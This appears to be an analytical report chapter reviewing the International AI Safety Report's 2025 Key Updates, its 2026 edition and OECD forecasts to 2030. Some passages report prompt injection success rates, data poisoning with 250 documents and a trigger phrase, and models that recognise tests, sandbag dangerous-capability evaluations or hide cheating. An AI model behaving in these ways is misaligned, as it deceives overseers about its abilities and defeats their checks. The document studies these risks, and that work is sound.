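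## The interim Key Updates of October and November 2025

The first full report came out just after o3 had made it out of date. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update*, write that AI is moving too quickly for a single yearly publication, because significant changes can happen within months or even weeks. They therefore began to issue Key Updates between full editions. The first, published on 15 October 2025, covers capabilities and risks. The second, published on 25 November, covers safeguards and risk management.

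*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl published with the first update, gives reasoning models as an example of rapid progress. In January these models were a recent development with uncertain implications, and by October millions of people used them every day. The article adds that people soon take such advances for granted, which makes it hard to judge how fast AI is improving.

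### Fewer writers and lighter review

Ninety-six experts contributed to the January report. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of both updates, with 16 other writers in October and 11 in November. Bengio kept final responsibility, and the Expert Advisory Panel gave "technical feedback only". Neither update records an objection from a panel member, although the rules for the first full edition allowed objections to be recorded.

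The updates also give less information about outside reviewers. The January report listed 14 AI companies that had commented, while the updates acknowledge only a few individuals. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page on the October update, *First key update* (2025), lists four Australian groups as contributors, including the Gradient Institute, but none of them appears in the update's own credits.

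### The October figures

The first update relies on benchmarks even more than the January report did. The table shows its main results and two from the article.

| Test | Earlier result | Latest result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (about 2,500 expert-level questions) | Under 5% (early 2024) | About 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 41% (late 2024) | Over 60% |
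| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science; from the article) | About 75% (December 2024) | 85% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics; from the article) | About 10% (start of 2025) | About 25% |
| METR's 50% time horizon | 18 minutes (a year earlier) | Over 2 hours |
| Simulated customer service | None given | Under 40% |
| Simulated work at a small software firm | None given | 30% |
| Open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip | None given | 12% |

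In July 2025, several models had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of the six problems.

The bottom three rows of results support one of the update's main warnings, that AI does much worse on realistic work than on standard tests. But the rows include no earlier results, so readers can't tell whether the gap is closing. The studies behind these rows first appeared between late 2024 and spring 2025, before the release of the models that set the records in August. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the age of the models tested.

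The October update's data series also don't always match those in the January report. The first full report gave a best score of 45% on SWE-bench for August 2024, but the update gives 41% for late 2024. The lower figure more likely reflects a change of source or test set-up than a decline in AI's ability to fix software, since the October figures come from Epoch AI.

The time horizon figures hold up better under this kind of check. The update's series starts at 18 minutes, a year before GPT-5, and the article's starts at about 40 minutes in January 2025. If both end at GPT-5's two hours and 17 minutes, each implies that the horizon doubled about every four months. These figures are all for the 50% horizon, and the much shorter 80% horizon is omitted.

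### What reasoning models changed

Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the gains since January to the methods behind reasoning models, not to larger training runs. Developers now reward a model during later training when it solves a problem correctly, and they also let it work longer before it answers. Training runs kept growing too, and the four largest models so far all came out in 2025.

The rewards work best where a computer or an answer key can check the result, as in mathematics and programming. This may explain why scores rose much faster in those fields than anyone has shown for office work.

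Sceptics still doubted, as they had in January, whether models really reason. One study found that reasoning models fail on problems above a certain level of complexity, however much computing power they have. The update also cites a drop in scores of as much as 65% when researchers rephrase the questions, but that result dates from October 2024, when OpenAI had only just released its first reasoning model.

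Contamination is a more serious problem for the coding scores. In one analysis, models reproduced up to 35% of the wording of SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark designed to limit contamination, the best model working without outside tools solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones.

Evidence on actual use was mixed. In a 2025 survey, 51% of professional developers used AI tools daily. Judging from the survey's other answers, about 81% used them at all, a figure more comparable to the 63% in the January report. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI help completed 26% more tasks. But a METR experiment found that 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI on large programs they knew well. Overall, jobs and wages had hardly changed.

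### New evidence on risk

The most important change on biological weapons since January was that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released new models with stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI did so because they could not rule out that their models would help someone make such a weapon, and Google DeepMind did so because it saw an early warning sign. These decisions are a kind of indicator of the danger, but they also depend on each company's caution, so a company with lower standards could release an equally capable model without new safeguards.

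The update also cites a test in which a model was better at troubleshooting virology experiments than 94% of the experts who took it. This goes further than January's evidence on written plans, because a beginner with a good plan would still find it hard to solve problems in the laboratory, but the test was itself done on paper. Bengio and colleagues note that many of the studies lack peer review or independent replication, and that experts disagree about how much current systems would help a realistic attacker.

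The cyber evidence covers both attack and defence. In a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was at least 95% confident that AI would make attacks more effective by 2027. The Key Update judged that AI still had significant difficulty carrying out a whole attack without human guidance, and that people working with AI were the main near-term threat. The break-in at Hugging Face nine months later showed that such a judgement can quickly become outdated.

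A small number of studies had also found models that recognised when they were being tested and misled the testers about their abilities or aims. This affects every capability indicator, because a model that deliberately does badly in a test will look safer than it is. The update stresses that the evidence comes mainly from laboratory experiments. The official announcement, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), is worded less carefully and presents the behaviour as increasingly common.

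### The November figures on safeguards

In the second Key Update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) turn from what AI can do to how well people can control it. They found far fewer numbers on control, and most of these measure how easily safeguards fail.

In a prompt injection attack, someone gives a model text designed to get round its safeguards. The success rate had been falling, but attackers who made ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the result would mean:

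1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5

This gives p of about 6.7%, so a single attempt would usually fail, but at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures. Still, a government that saw only the single-attempt rate would think the safeguards much stronger than one that saw the 50-attempt rate. The finding is based on a chart in Anthropic's documentation for one of its own models.

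Another result concerns data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in a model's training data. As few as 250 documents were enough to make a model misbehave when a particular phrase later appeared in its input, regardless of the model's size. Developers therefore can't rely on a larger training set to dilute the poisoned documents.

Developers respond to such weaknesses by combining several safeguards, a strategy called defence in depth. If three safeguards each stopped 80% of attacks independently, fewer than 1% would get through. But the update cites research in which attackers designed an attack to break each layer in turn, so the real protection can be much weaker than calculated.

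The Key Update also estimates that open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Even a short lag can mean a large gap in ability. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model a full year behind has one-eighth of the leader's horizon. For safety, the delay matters more than the gap, because it is roughly how long governments have before anyone can download an ability that first appeared in a closed model. Methods for making downloaded models safe were immature, and users could undo some of them by retraining a model on fewer than 100 examples.

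### Twelve companies with safety frameworks

The update's headline figure for risk management is at least 12 companies with a published safety framework, more than twice as many as at the start of 2025. A safety framework describes how a company will test its most advanced models and what it will do if they become dangerous.

The figure came from METR, whose *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) had listed the same 12 companies in March. The number had grown quickly early in the year and then stopped, so "more than doubled in 2025" was true but suggested that the growth was continuing.

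Twenty companies had promised a framework, either by signing the commitments made at the Seoul summit in 2024 or by joining them later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six of them that had published nothing, including France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR does not count. The share that had kept the promise was therefore 60%, or 70% if those documents are included.

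The 12 documents differ widely in content, as METR's analysis from March shows.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Plans to update the policy | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 |

Five of the 12 companies had not said when they would stop developing a dangerous model, which is arguably the most important thing for a framework to specify.

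A month after the update, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the same companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that had helped devise the standard behind the criteria, so the low scores partly reflect SaferAI's view of what a framework should contain. The scores also measure only the written frameworks, not what the companies did. Even so, the study separates strong promises from weak ones, which a count cannot do. Malcolm Murray also helped write both Key Updates.

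A count of companies also stays the same when one of them changes its framework, whether the new rules are stricter or looser. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 to version 3.4. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these documents, reproduces the change log of a related Anthropic framework. The log shows that between March and July 2026, the company revised its thresholds for AI that automates research and for new chemical and biological weapons.

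The content of companies' frameworks matters more now that laws refer to them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which encourages companies to keep their promises but also to make them vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) found that frameworks still had "weak teeth", and that some lacked numerical thresholds or properly independent audits.

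Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures are voluntary, that the frameworks often do not connect a model's abilities to real harm, and that their effectiveness is uncertain. But the highlights include the count, which is easier to remember than these qualifications.

### How much time the updates saved

The table shows how long three findings took to reach readers. The last column shows how long readers would have waited if they had relied only on the next full edition, which the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report released on 3 February 2026.

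| Finding | Date of the event or source | Delay until a Key Update | Delay until the next full edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | About 3 months | About 6½ months |
| 250 documents can poison a model | October 2025 | Under 2 months | About 4 months |
| 12 companies have safety frameworks | 26 March 2025 | 8 months | Over 10 months |

The updates published evidence sooner than the next full edition would have, but they did not process it much faster than a full edition does. The January 2025 report stopped taking evidence 55 days before publication, and its GPQA score, from September 2024, was four to five months old by the time the report came out. The October update was also out of date on release, though to a lesser degree, because the best SWE-bench score had already risen from just over 60% to over 70%.

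The timing of the updates limited their benefit more than the drafting did. The two came out 41 days apart, after more than eight months with none. A discovery made just after the January report's December 2024 deadline could not be included until the first update, about ten months later, or the next full edition, after 14 months. An update in June would have cut the delay to six months and could have included METR's count of frameworks.

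Bengio's team does not appear to have issued another Key Update since February 2026. In June 2026, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page on the November update, *Second key update* (2025), still described it as the second of two. One possible reason for the apparent lack of a new update is that Bengio now also co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, which published a preliminary report on 1 July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

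*New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that, during the gap, the US government asked Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict access to powerful new models. That September, Bengio warned in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that leading companies' agents had autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks and had altered their answers to hide cheating.

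## The second International AI Safety Report, February 2026

Bengio's team released the second full edition on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing, having also led the Key Updates. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so its newest findings were about two months old on release.

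Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila still ran the secretariat. PR Newswire's launch announcement, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), credits the UK government alone with commissioning the report, while Bengio and colleagues say the mandate came from the world leaders at Bletchley Park. The Expert Advisory Panel again gave "technical feedback only", and the writers decided which comments to use.

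Eighteen companies reviewed drafts, up from 14. OpenAI joined the reviewers, filling an obvious gap, since so much of the evidence concerns its models. China's Zhipu dropped out, and no other Chinese company took its place. Roel Dobbe, who had criticised the first edition for treating safety as a technical matter, was an informal reviewer. The new edition has a section on how society can withstand AI failures, and its review of risk management covers methods from system safety, Dobbe's field.

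### From thirteen risks to eight

The second edition covers eight risks, down from 13 in the first. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, the environment, privacy, copyright, the global divide in AI research and market concentration. They added human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own views and act on them. A footnote mentions the first four omissions, but the other two are apparent only from comparing the tables of contents.

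The second International AI Safety Report concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. To explain this change, it cites the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments said that "particular safety risks" arise there, and "extensive consultation", without saying who asked for the change. It also says that the new UN scientific panel can cover broader social effects, and that a careful review of evidence is most useful where scientific evidence is most limited.

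The Bletchley text is the weakest of these reasons because it supports either choice. The writers acknowledge that the Declaration also recognises AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The division of labour with the UN makes more sense, but the UN panel did not publish even a preliminary report until July, so readers had to wait at least five months for the subjects left to it.

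The boundary is also loose. The report covers apps that make fake nude pictures, which are often free and need no technical skill, and lonely people's dependence on chatbots, which don't have to be the most advanced on the market to have this effect. Yet it leaves out bias in the newest and most powerful models.

The 2026 report uses some figures from the January 2025 report to make different points. The earlier report treated the projection that AI would soon use as much electricity as Austria or Finland as evidence of environmental harm, while the new one includes it in a discussion of whether power shortages will slow AI down. The estimate that a single company may own 10% to 40% of the AI chips in the world's data centres first illustrated market concentration, and now supports the argument that the biggest developers can get enough chips to keep growing.

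It is odd that the second report dropped market concentration, because people close to the project still worry about it. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes that this edition reviews "concentration of power", although it has no section on the subject. In Transformer's launch-day interview, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that the problem of monopolies built or preserved with AI gets too little attention.

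### Capabilities at the end of 2025

The main chart of AI capabilities tracks scores on four benchmarks from April 2023 to November 2025. SWE-bench Verified tests programming, GPQA Diamond tests science, and MATH and FrontierMath test mathematics. Two of the four had little room left to measure progress. OpenAI's o1 had scored 94.8% on MATH by the time of the first edition, and the best models had since passed 80% on GPQA Diamond, which is higher than people with PhDs in the subject score.

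FrontierMath had the most room for improvement. Mathematicians wrote new problems for it and kept them unpublished so that models could not see them in training. About a quarter are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half need graduate-level knowledge, and the rest are research questions that can take a leading mathematician hours or days. The best systems scored under 2% when the benchmark came out in 2024, and GPT-5 later reached about 25%. Models had also solved some of the hardest problems, not only those in the easiest quarter.

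The second International AI Safety Report uses METR's time horizons for software tasks. Its summary gives a horizon of about half an hour at an 80% success rate, which other passages put at 25 minutes or at 20 to 30 minutes. At a 50% success rate, the horizon is just over two hours in one passage and 2.5 hours in another. PR Newswire told journalists that AI could complete tasks of "multiple hours" but left out the success rate, so newspapers received a figure several times larger than the one in the report's summary.

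One of these numbers does not fit the others. Bengio and colleagues write that models with a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours succeed less than 25% of the time at four hours. METR's curve has only two unknowns, so the two horizons are enough to check this. With an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 150, the slope and the success rate at four hours (240 minutes) are:

β = ln 4 / ln(150/25) ≈ 0.77

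p = σ(0.77 × ln(150/240)) ≈ 0.41

The curve therefore predicts success about 41% of the time. Either actual success rates fall faster than the curve predicts, or the 25% figure is wrong. The difference is large enough to change the conclusions of a reader planning for four-hour tasks.

The report's time horizons were also a little out of date. Its figure of just over two hours matches GPT-5, from August 2025, but Cotra's estimate for the leading model in January 2026 was already about five hours.

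The main adoption figure, at least 700 million weekly users of "leading AI systems", counts only ChatGPT users, up from 200 million a year earlier. It is a safe minimum because other companies have users too, and the figure in the introduction is almost a billion. The figures for individual countries come mostly from Microsoft's data on Windows computers, which its researchers adjusted for phone use and computer ownership. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore lead, with more than half of working-age people using AI.

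### A figure for each risk

The table gives a main figure for each of the eight risks and the largest gap that the writers identify.

| Risk | Main figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | 2.2% of over 16,000 people in ten countries said someone had made fake intimate images of them | How common AI fraud and blackmail are, and how much damage they do |
| Influence and manipulation | Conversations with AI shifted people's views on policy by 12 percentage points in a study of about 77,000 | Evidence that this works outside experiments |
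| Cyberattacks | AI did 80% to 90% of the work in one real intrusion | Whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more severe |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards | Studies of how much AI helps with real weapons |
| Unreliable systems | Models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions in one study | Standard tests for AI agents |
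| Loss of control | No overall measure, only tests of separate abilities | Agreement on which abilities would be dangerous, and at what level |
| Labour market | AI could affect work in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies | Data on which occupations actually use AI |
| Human autonomy | 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment | An agreed definition of autonomy, and long-term studies |

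Some of these figures are closer to actual harm than those in the first edition. The new survey counts victims, while the first edition's main deepfake figure counted people who had seen one. If ChatGPT has 700 million weekly users, the 0.15% figure for attachment represents about a million people, but the estimate is OpenAI's own and doesn't show that the chatbot caused the attachment.

The evidence on deepfakes includes a chart from the OECD's incident monitor, which the first edition mentioned without using its numbers. Bengio and colleagues write that monthly reports have risen significantly since 2021. They do not adjust for the growth in news about AI, although the OECD found that the overall rise in its recorded incidents disappears after that adjustment. They do warn that data remain limited on how common and serious these crimes are.

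Persuasion is easier to study than crime because researchers can run experiments. In one, written arguments by AI moved people's views on policy by 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for arguments by humans. Larger models are more persuasive, by about 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. But outside the laboratory, someone has to get people to read the message, and those people may hear the opposite view the same day. Only about 1% of the content that social media sites flagged as misleading came from AI.

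The cyber figure measures how the attackers divided the work, not how well they did. Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* identifies Anthropic as the source. Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool against 30 targets and broken into a handful of them, with people still making the critical decisions. AI performance in hacking contests was also uneven. One system finished in the top 3% of a competition for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

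For biological weapons, the most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare people who have an AI system with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used older models. A newer study by Anthropic found that a model without safeguards helped substantially. All of these studies use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous work, because doing the actual work could break national laws and international treaties.

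Loss of control has no comparable experiment. Bengio and colleagues explain that it would require an AI system with the ability to escape human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as one with access to cloud computers or power grids. Most available tests cover only the first of these. A model that does well on all of the tests could pose little danger if it has few permissions, while a weaker model with access to a company's servers might do more damage.

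The labour figure measures exposure, which means only that AI could do or assist with some of a job's tasks. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, but other studies found fewer jobs for young workers in the most exposed occupations. On one freelance platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% in the four months after ChatGPT's release.

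Several of the dropped subjects, such as electricity use and chip ownership, were among the easiest to measure because they can be metered or counted. The narrower scope therefore left the project with a larger share of risks for which nobody has a good indicator. The writers would fairly answer that governments most need help with these risks, but focusing on them makes progress from one edition to the next harder to see.

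### The evaluation gap

Many of the warnings in the report concern what it calls the evaluation gap. The tests companies run on a model before release often fail to predict how it performs or what harm it does in use.

The tests themselves are part of the problem. A model can sometimes guess the right option in a multiple-choice test by using a shortcut that wouldn't work elsewhere. Most developers do not track or disclose whether test questions ended up in the training data. Automatic marking also misses a lot. In one study, an AI agent wrote code that worked, but people had to do considerable work on its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Something as ordinary as a pop-up advertisement on a website can also derail an agent's whole task.

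Other differences appear only when people talk to a model. Researchers trained language models to sound warmer, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly changed, so a company that looked only at those scores would have thought the warmer models were just as safe.

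Although these examples suggest that tests overstate AI's abilities, tests can also understate them. Outside researchers have given some models better software tools and found stronger hacking abilities than the developers' own tests had shown. Models can also do badly on purpose. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after reading that a high score would restrict their use. During one such test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it might be taking part in a test.

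That last finding is the most serious for anyone who relies on capability indicators. Researchers can replace a contaminated benchmark with a new one, but if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, the new test may have the same flaw. Bengio told Transformer that several such concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". Most of the evidence still comes from experiments designed to provoke the behaviour, so it shows that models can behave this way but not how often they do.

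The second International AI Safety Report also lists information that exists but is hidden from outsiders. Developers rarely reveal what data they train on, and they use models internally that are more capable than those they sell. Governments lack a "single, comprehensive, and continuously updated synthesis of AI capabilities", much as they did a year earlier. The OECD published its nine scales in the meantime, and the report mentions them among efforts to improve evaluation, but their ratings date from November 2024, so they do not meet that description.

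### What "most experts agree" AI cannot do

The section on capabilities includes a table of what "most experts agree" general-purpose AI can and cannot do. The second half lists five things it cannot do:

- carry out projects of several days independently;
- write text without false statements, with very high reliability;
- do useful work with robots, such as housework;
- solve maths and science problems that need new insight or long chains of combined reasoning;
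- perform as well in languages with little digital presence as in English.

The table cites no survey, so nobody can check whether most experts agreed. It also sets no thresholds, so "useful" housework and "very high" reliability are matters of opinion, and those entries are hard to refute. The entries on mathematics and long projects are easier to test, and events in 2026 tested both.

In May, three months after the table was published, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). Mathematicians had worked on the problem for 80 years, so it is hard to see how anyone could settle it without new insight.

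On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was until then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Unlike a disproof, this result could not rest on a single clever counterexample. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof by computer, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The table's entry on mathematics does not require AI to work alone,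 so the result contradicts it even though a human guided the work.

This entry was already doubtful when the team wrote it. A few pages later, Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems had discovered algorithms more efficient than long-standing human ones, which seems to require some insight. In the same passage, they attribute these algorithms more to well-designed systems built around a model than to the model's own ability, but the table is about AI systems, so the tools around the model should count. They also report that models solved some research-level problems in FrontierMath.

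The report's entry on long projects was right when it was written, because a system that succeeds half the time on tasks of two to five hours cannot be trusted with a project of several days. But the entry began to go out of date almost immediately. In February 2026, the best models were estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human about 12 hours, or a day and a half of work. By November, the estimate was about a working week.

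Large software rewrites also involved more than a few hours' work. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving the Bun project, about 535,000 lines of code, to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent, more than 800,000 lines, in about three and a half months. Engineer's Codex's *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) reports that one engineer drove most of that work, with a team in support.

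People supervised both projects, so neither was independent. Rewriting a program also suits AI unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. A stronger example comes from theoretical computer science, where the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved a long-open conjecture about quantum computers. Its AI research system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

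The entry was therefore out of date within nine months for projects whose results a computer or an expert can check. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks suggests that the entry may still be right for ordinary office work.

Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues had qualified the same point, writing that reliable automation of long tasks was infeasible "for now", and the Irish Examiner included that qualification. The table's heading uses "cannot" without qualification. With a dated threshold, such as "no system completes half of all two-day software tasks as of November 2025", officials would have known exactly when to stop relying on the claim. The project could also have corrected the table in a Key Update after the Erdős result.

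The section on cyberattacks became outdated in a similar way. The International AI Safety Report stated that AI could not yet carry out attacks autonomously and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic later found in its test records took place in April, two months after publication.

### The United States withholds its support

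The American government took part in the first edition through Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, but it did not back the second. Bengio confirmed this at the time of the launch, saying the government had commented on earlier versions and then declined to sign the final one. The department did not respond to a request for comment, so it is unclear whether officials objected to something in the text or wanted to leave another international project. The United States had withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January.

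The second edition lists 29 countries on its panel, the same ones as the first edition without the United States. Bengio listed 30 in the first edition, along with the EU, the OECD and the UN, and still gave the number as 30 in the October update. The second edition describes the panel as representing "over 30 countries and international organisations", which is true of the combined total of 32. Readers have to count the names to notice the change, and someone reading quickly could easily think that the number of countries had grown.

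No published evidence shows that the decision changed the text. The phrase "technical feedback only" had already appeared in October, which counts against reading it as a response to American reluctance. The removal of bias and the environment could have been an attempt to keep American support, but no document supports that suspicion, and any such attempt failed. The panel's comments on drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot see what the American officials asked for or whether the writers agreed.

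The effect on the evidence was probably small, because no government had a veto, American academics helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. The loss of authority is more serious, because 64.5% of the notable AI models of 2024 came from the United States. A British or Kenyan official who wants to discuss the risks of those models with an American counterpart can no longer start from an assessment that both governments have backed.

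## Official scenarios and forecasts of AI progress to 2030

The first International AI Safety Report said that AI progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, but gave no numbers for any of the three. The second edition is more specific about the years to 2030. It includes four scenarios from the OECD, projections of the computing power, algorithms and data that go into AI, and expert forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Most of these can be tested against what happened in 2026.

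### How the OECD built its four scenarios

The scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper that the OECD published on 3 February 2026, the same day as the Safety Report. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) reviewed research available up to October 2025 and interviewed nine experts in computer science and robotics. They asked what the best systems would reliably do in 2030, what they would still fail at, and how much human help they would need. Delegates from nine countries contributed, and an OECD expert group reviewed the scenarios.

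The outcome depends heavily on two uncertainties. One is whether bigger training runs will keep producing more useful models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the company marketed as its largest model, scored much higher than earlier models on a range of benchmarks. Yet users did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, whose output cost a fifteenth as much. The other is whether training models to reason improves their performance beyond subjects such as mathematics and programming.

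| Scenario | What the best AI can do in 2030 | Length of software task it completes half the time | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much the same as in 2025: short, clearly defined tasks, with detailed instructions and checking by people | 4 hours | Airliner speeds after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Well-defined computer tasks that take people hours or days; people still review important decisions | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
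| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that take people a month, under high-level direction; some physical work outside factories | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Most or all mental work, at human level or above, including revising its own long-term plans; robots still mostly lag behind people | Over a month | The falling cost of DNA sequencing |

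Hobbs and colleagues also rated each scenario on the OECD's nine capability scales, starting from the ratings of late 2024. If progress stalls, all nine stay at level 2 or 3. If it slows, language reaches level 4, while social interaction, problem solving and metacognition reach level 3. If it continues, six scales are at level 4 and the other three at level 3. If it accelerates, seven reach level 5 and the two robotics scales reach level 4. Hobbs and colleagues describe these scores as hypothetical. Eight variants allow for uneven progress, such as a "digital-only AI" that is good at computer work but clumsy in the physical world.

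The Safety Report reprints the scenarios in shortened form, without the ratings, the variants or the projected task lengths. It compares AI to a useful assistant if progress slows, an expert collaborator if it continues and a human-level remote worker if it accelerates.

The two documents describe the same range of futures, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they draw largely on the same people. Bengio was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, and six of the others were senior advisers to the Safety Report. An eighth worked at Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff help run the report's secretariat. The Safety Report's lead writers also gave the OECD input.

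### A month of 730 hours

The task lengths in the table are easy to misread because the OECD counts in 24-hour days. Hobbs and colleagues started from GPT-5's 50% time horizon of 137 minutes. For "progress continues", they assumed it would double every seven months, the rate METR measured between 2019 and early 2025. Eight doublings give about 35,000 minutes by mid-2030, or 24 days of continuous work. A person working normal hours would need about three and a half months.

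The OECD's "month" is therefore 730 hours, while METR's working month is 167. As a result, the scenario in which progress merely continues leads to much longer software projects than its description suggests. (Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes, probably a misreading of two hours and 17 minutes, but the projections use the right figure.)

In the stalling scenario, the horizon doubles once more and stops. In the slowing scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in the accelerating scenario, each comes 10% faster. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and also test other values. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027, but at 3% it could take until 2034.

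### Compute, algorithms and data

Bengio and colleagues give yearly growth rates for three inputs. Compounding them over five years shows how different the inputs are.

| Input | Growth per year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 5 times | About 3,100 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2 to 6 times | 32 to 7,800 times |
| Training data | 2.5 times | About 98 times |

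The report's first compute figure for 2030, roughly 3,000-fold growth, extends the trend of fivefold annual growth for five years (5⁵ = 3,125). But the report also says that compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data. That equals three years of growth at the same rate (5³ = 125), or five years at only 2.6 times a year.

The two projections differ by a factor of 25. They are inconsistent if they cover the same period, because the report also says that growth at current rates is feasible until around 2030. The report does not explain the 125-fold figure, which may start from a later date or a larger model.

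Cost makes a 125-fold increase in the size of the largest training runs by 2030 more believable than a 3,000-fold increase. According to the report, the largest runs already cost about $500 million in computing. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that each dollar buys about 30% more computing every year. On those figures, a run 125 times as large would cost about $17 billion in 2030, and one 3,000 times as large would cost roughly $400 billion, close to the $500 billion that OpenAI has announced for its entire data centre programme.

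The starting point is uncertain too. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ operations by 2025, so a fivefold increase would put the largest of 2026 above 5 × 10²⁶. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10²⁶ operations. It added that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the company's remark that many models used "considerably less" and notes that the limit includes later training as well as the initial stage.

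A commenter in the same discussion points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more, so the disclosure doesn't refute the fivefold trend, which concerns only the biggest runs. But it does show that a company can lead the field with a fifth or less of the compute that the trend implies. As backslashN argues, this complicates any international agreement that relies on monitoring large clusters of chips.

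Better algorithms are the likely explanation. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms produced only 5% to 40% of the gains between 2012 and 2023, with larger models, more data and more compute producing the rest. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated in recent years. Both can be right, since they cover different periods. If so, a forecast based mainly on compute would miss much of what now drives progress.

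Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discusses pretraining loss as a possible replacement. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have both now published their models' losses. However, pretraining loss does not reflect the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to reason through problems.

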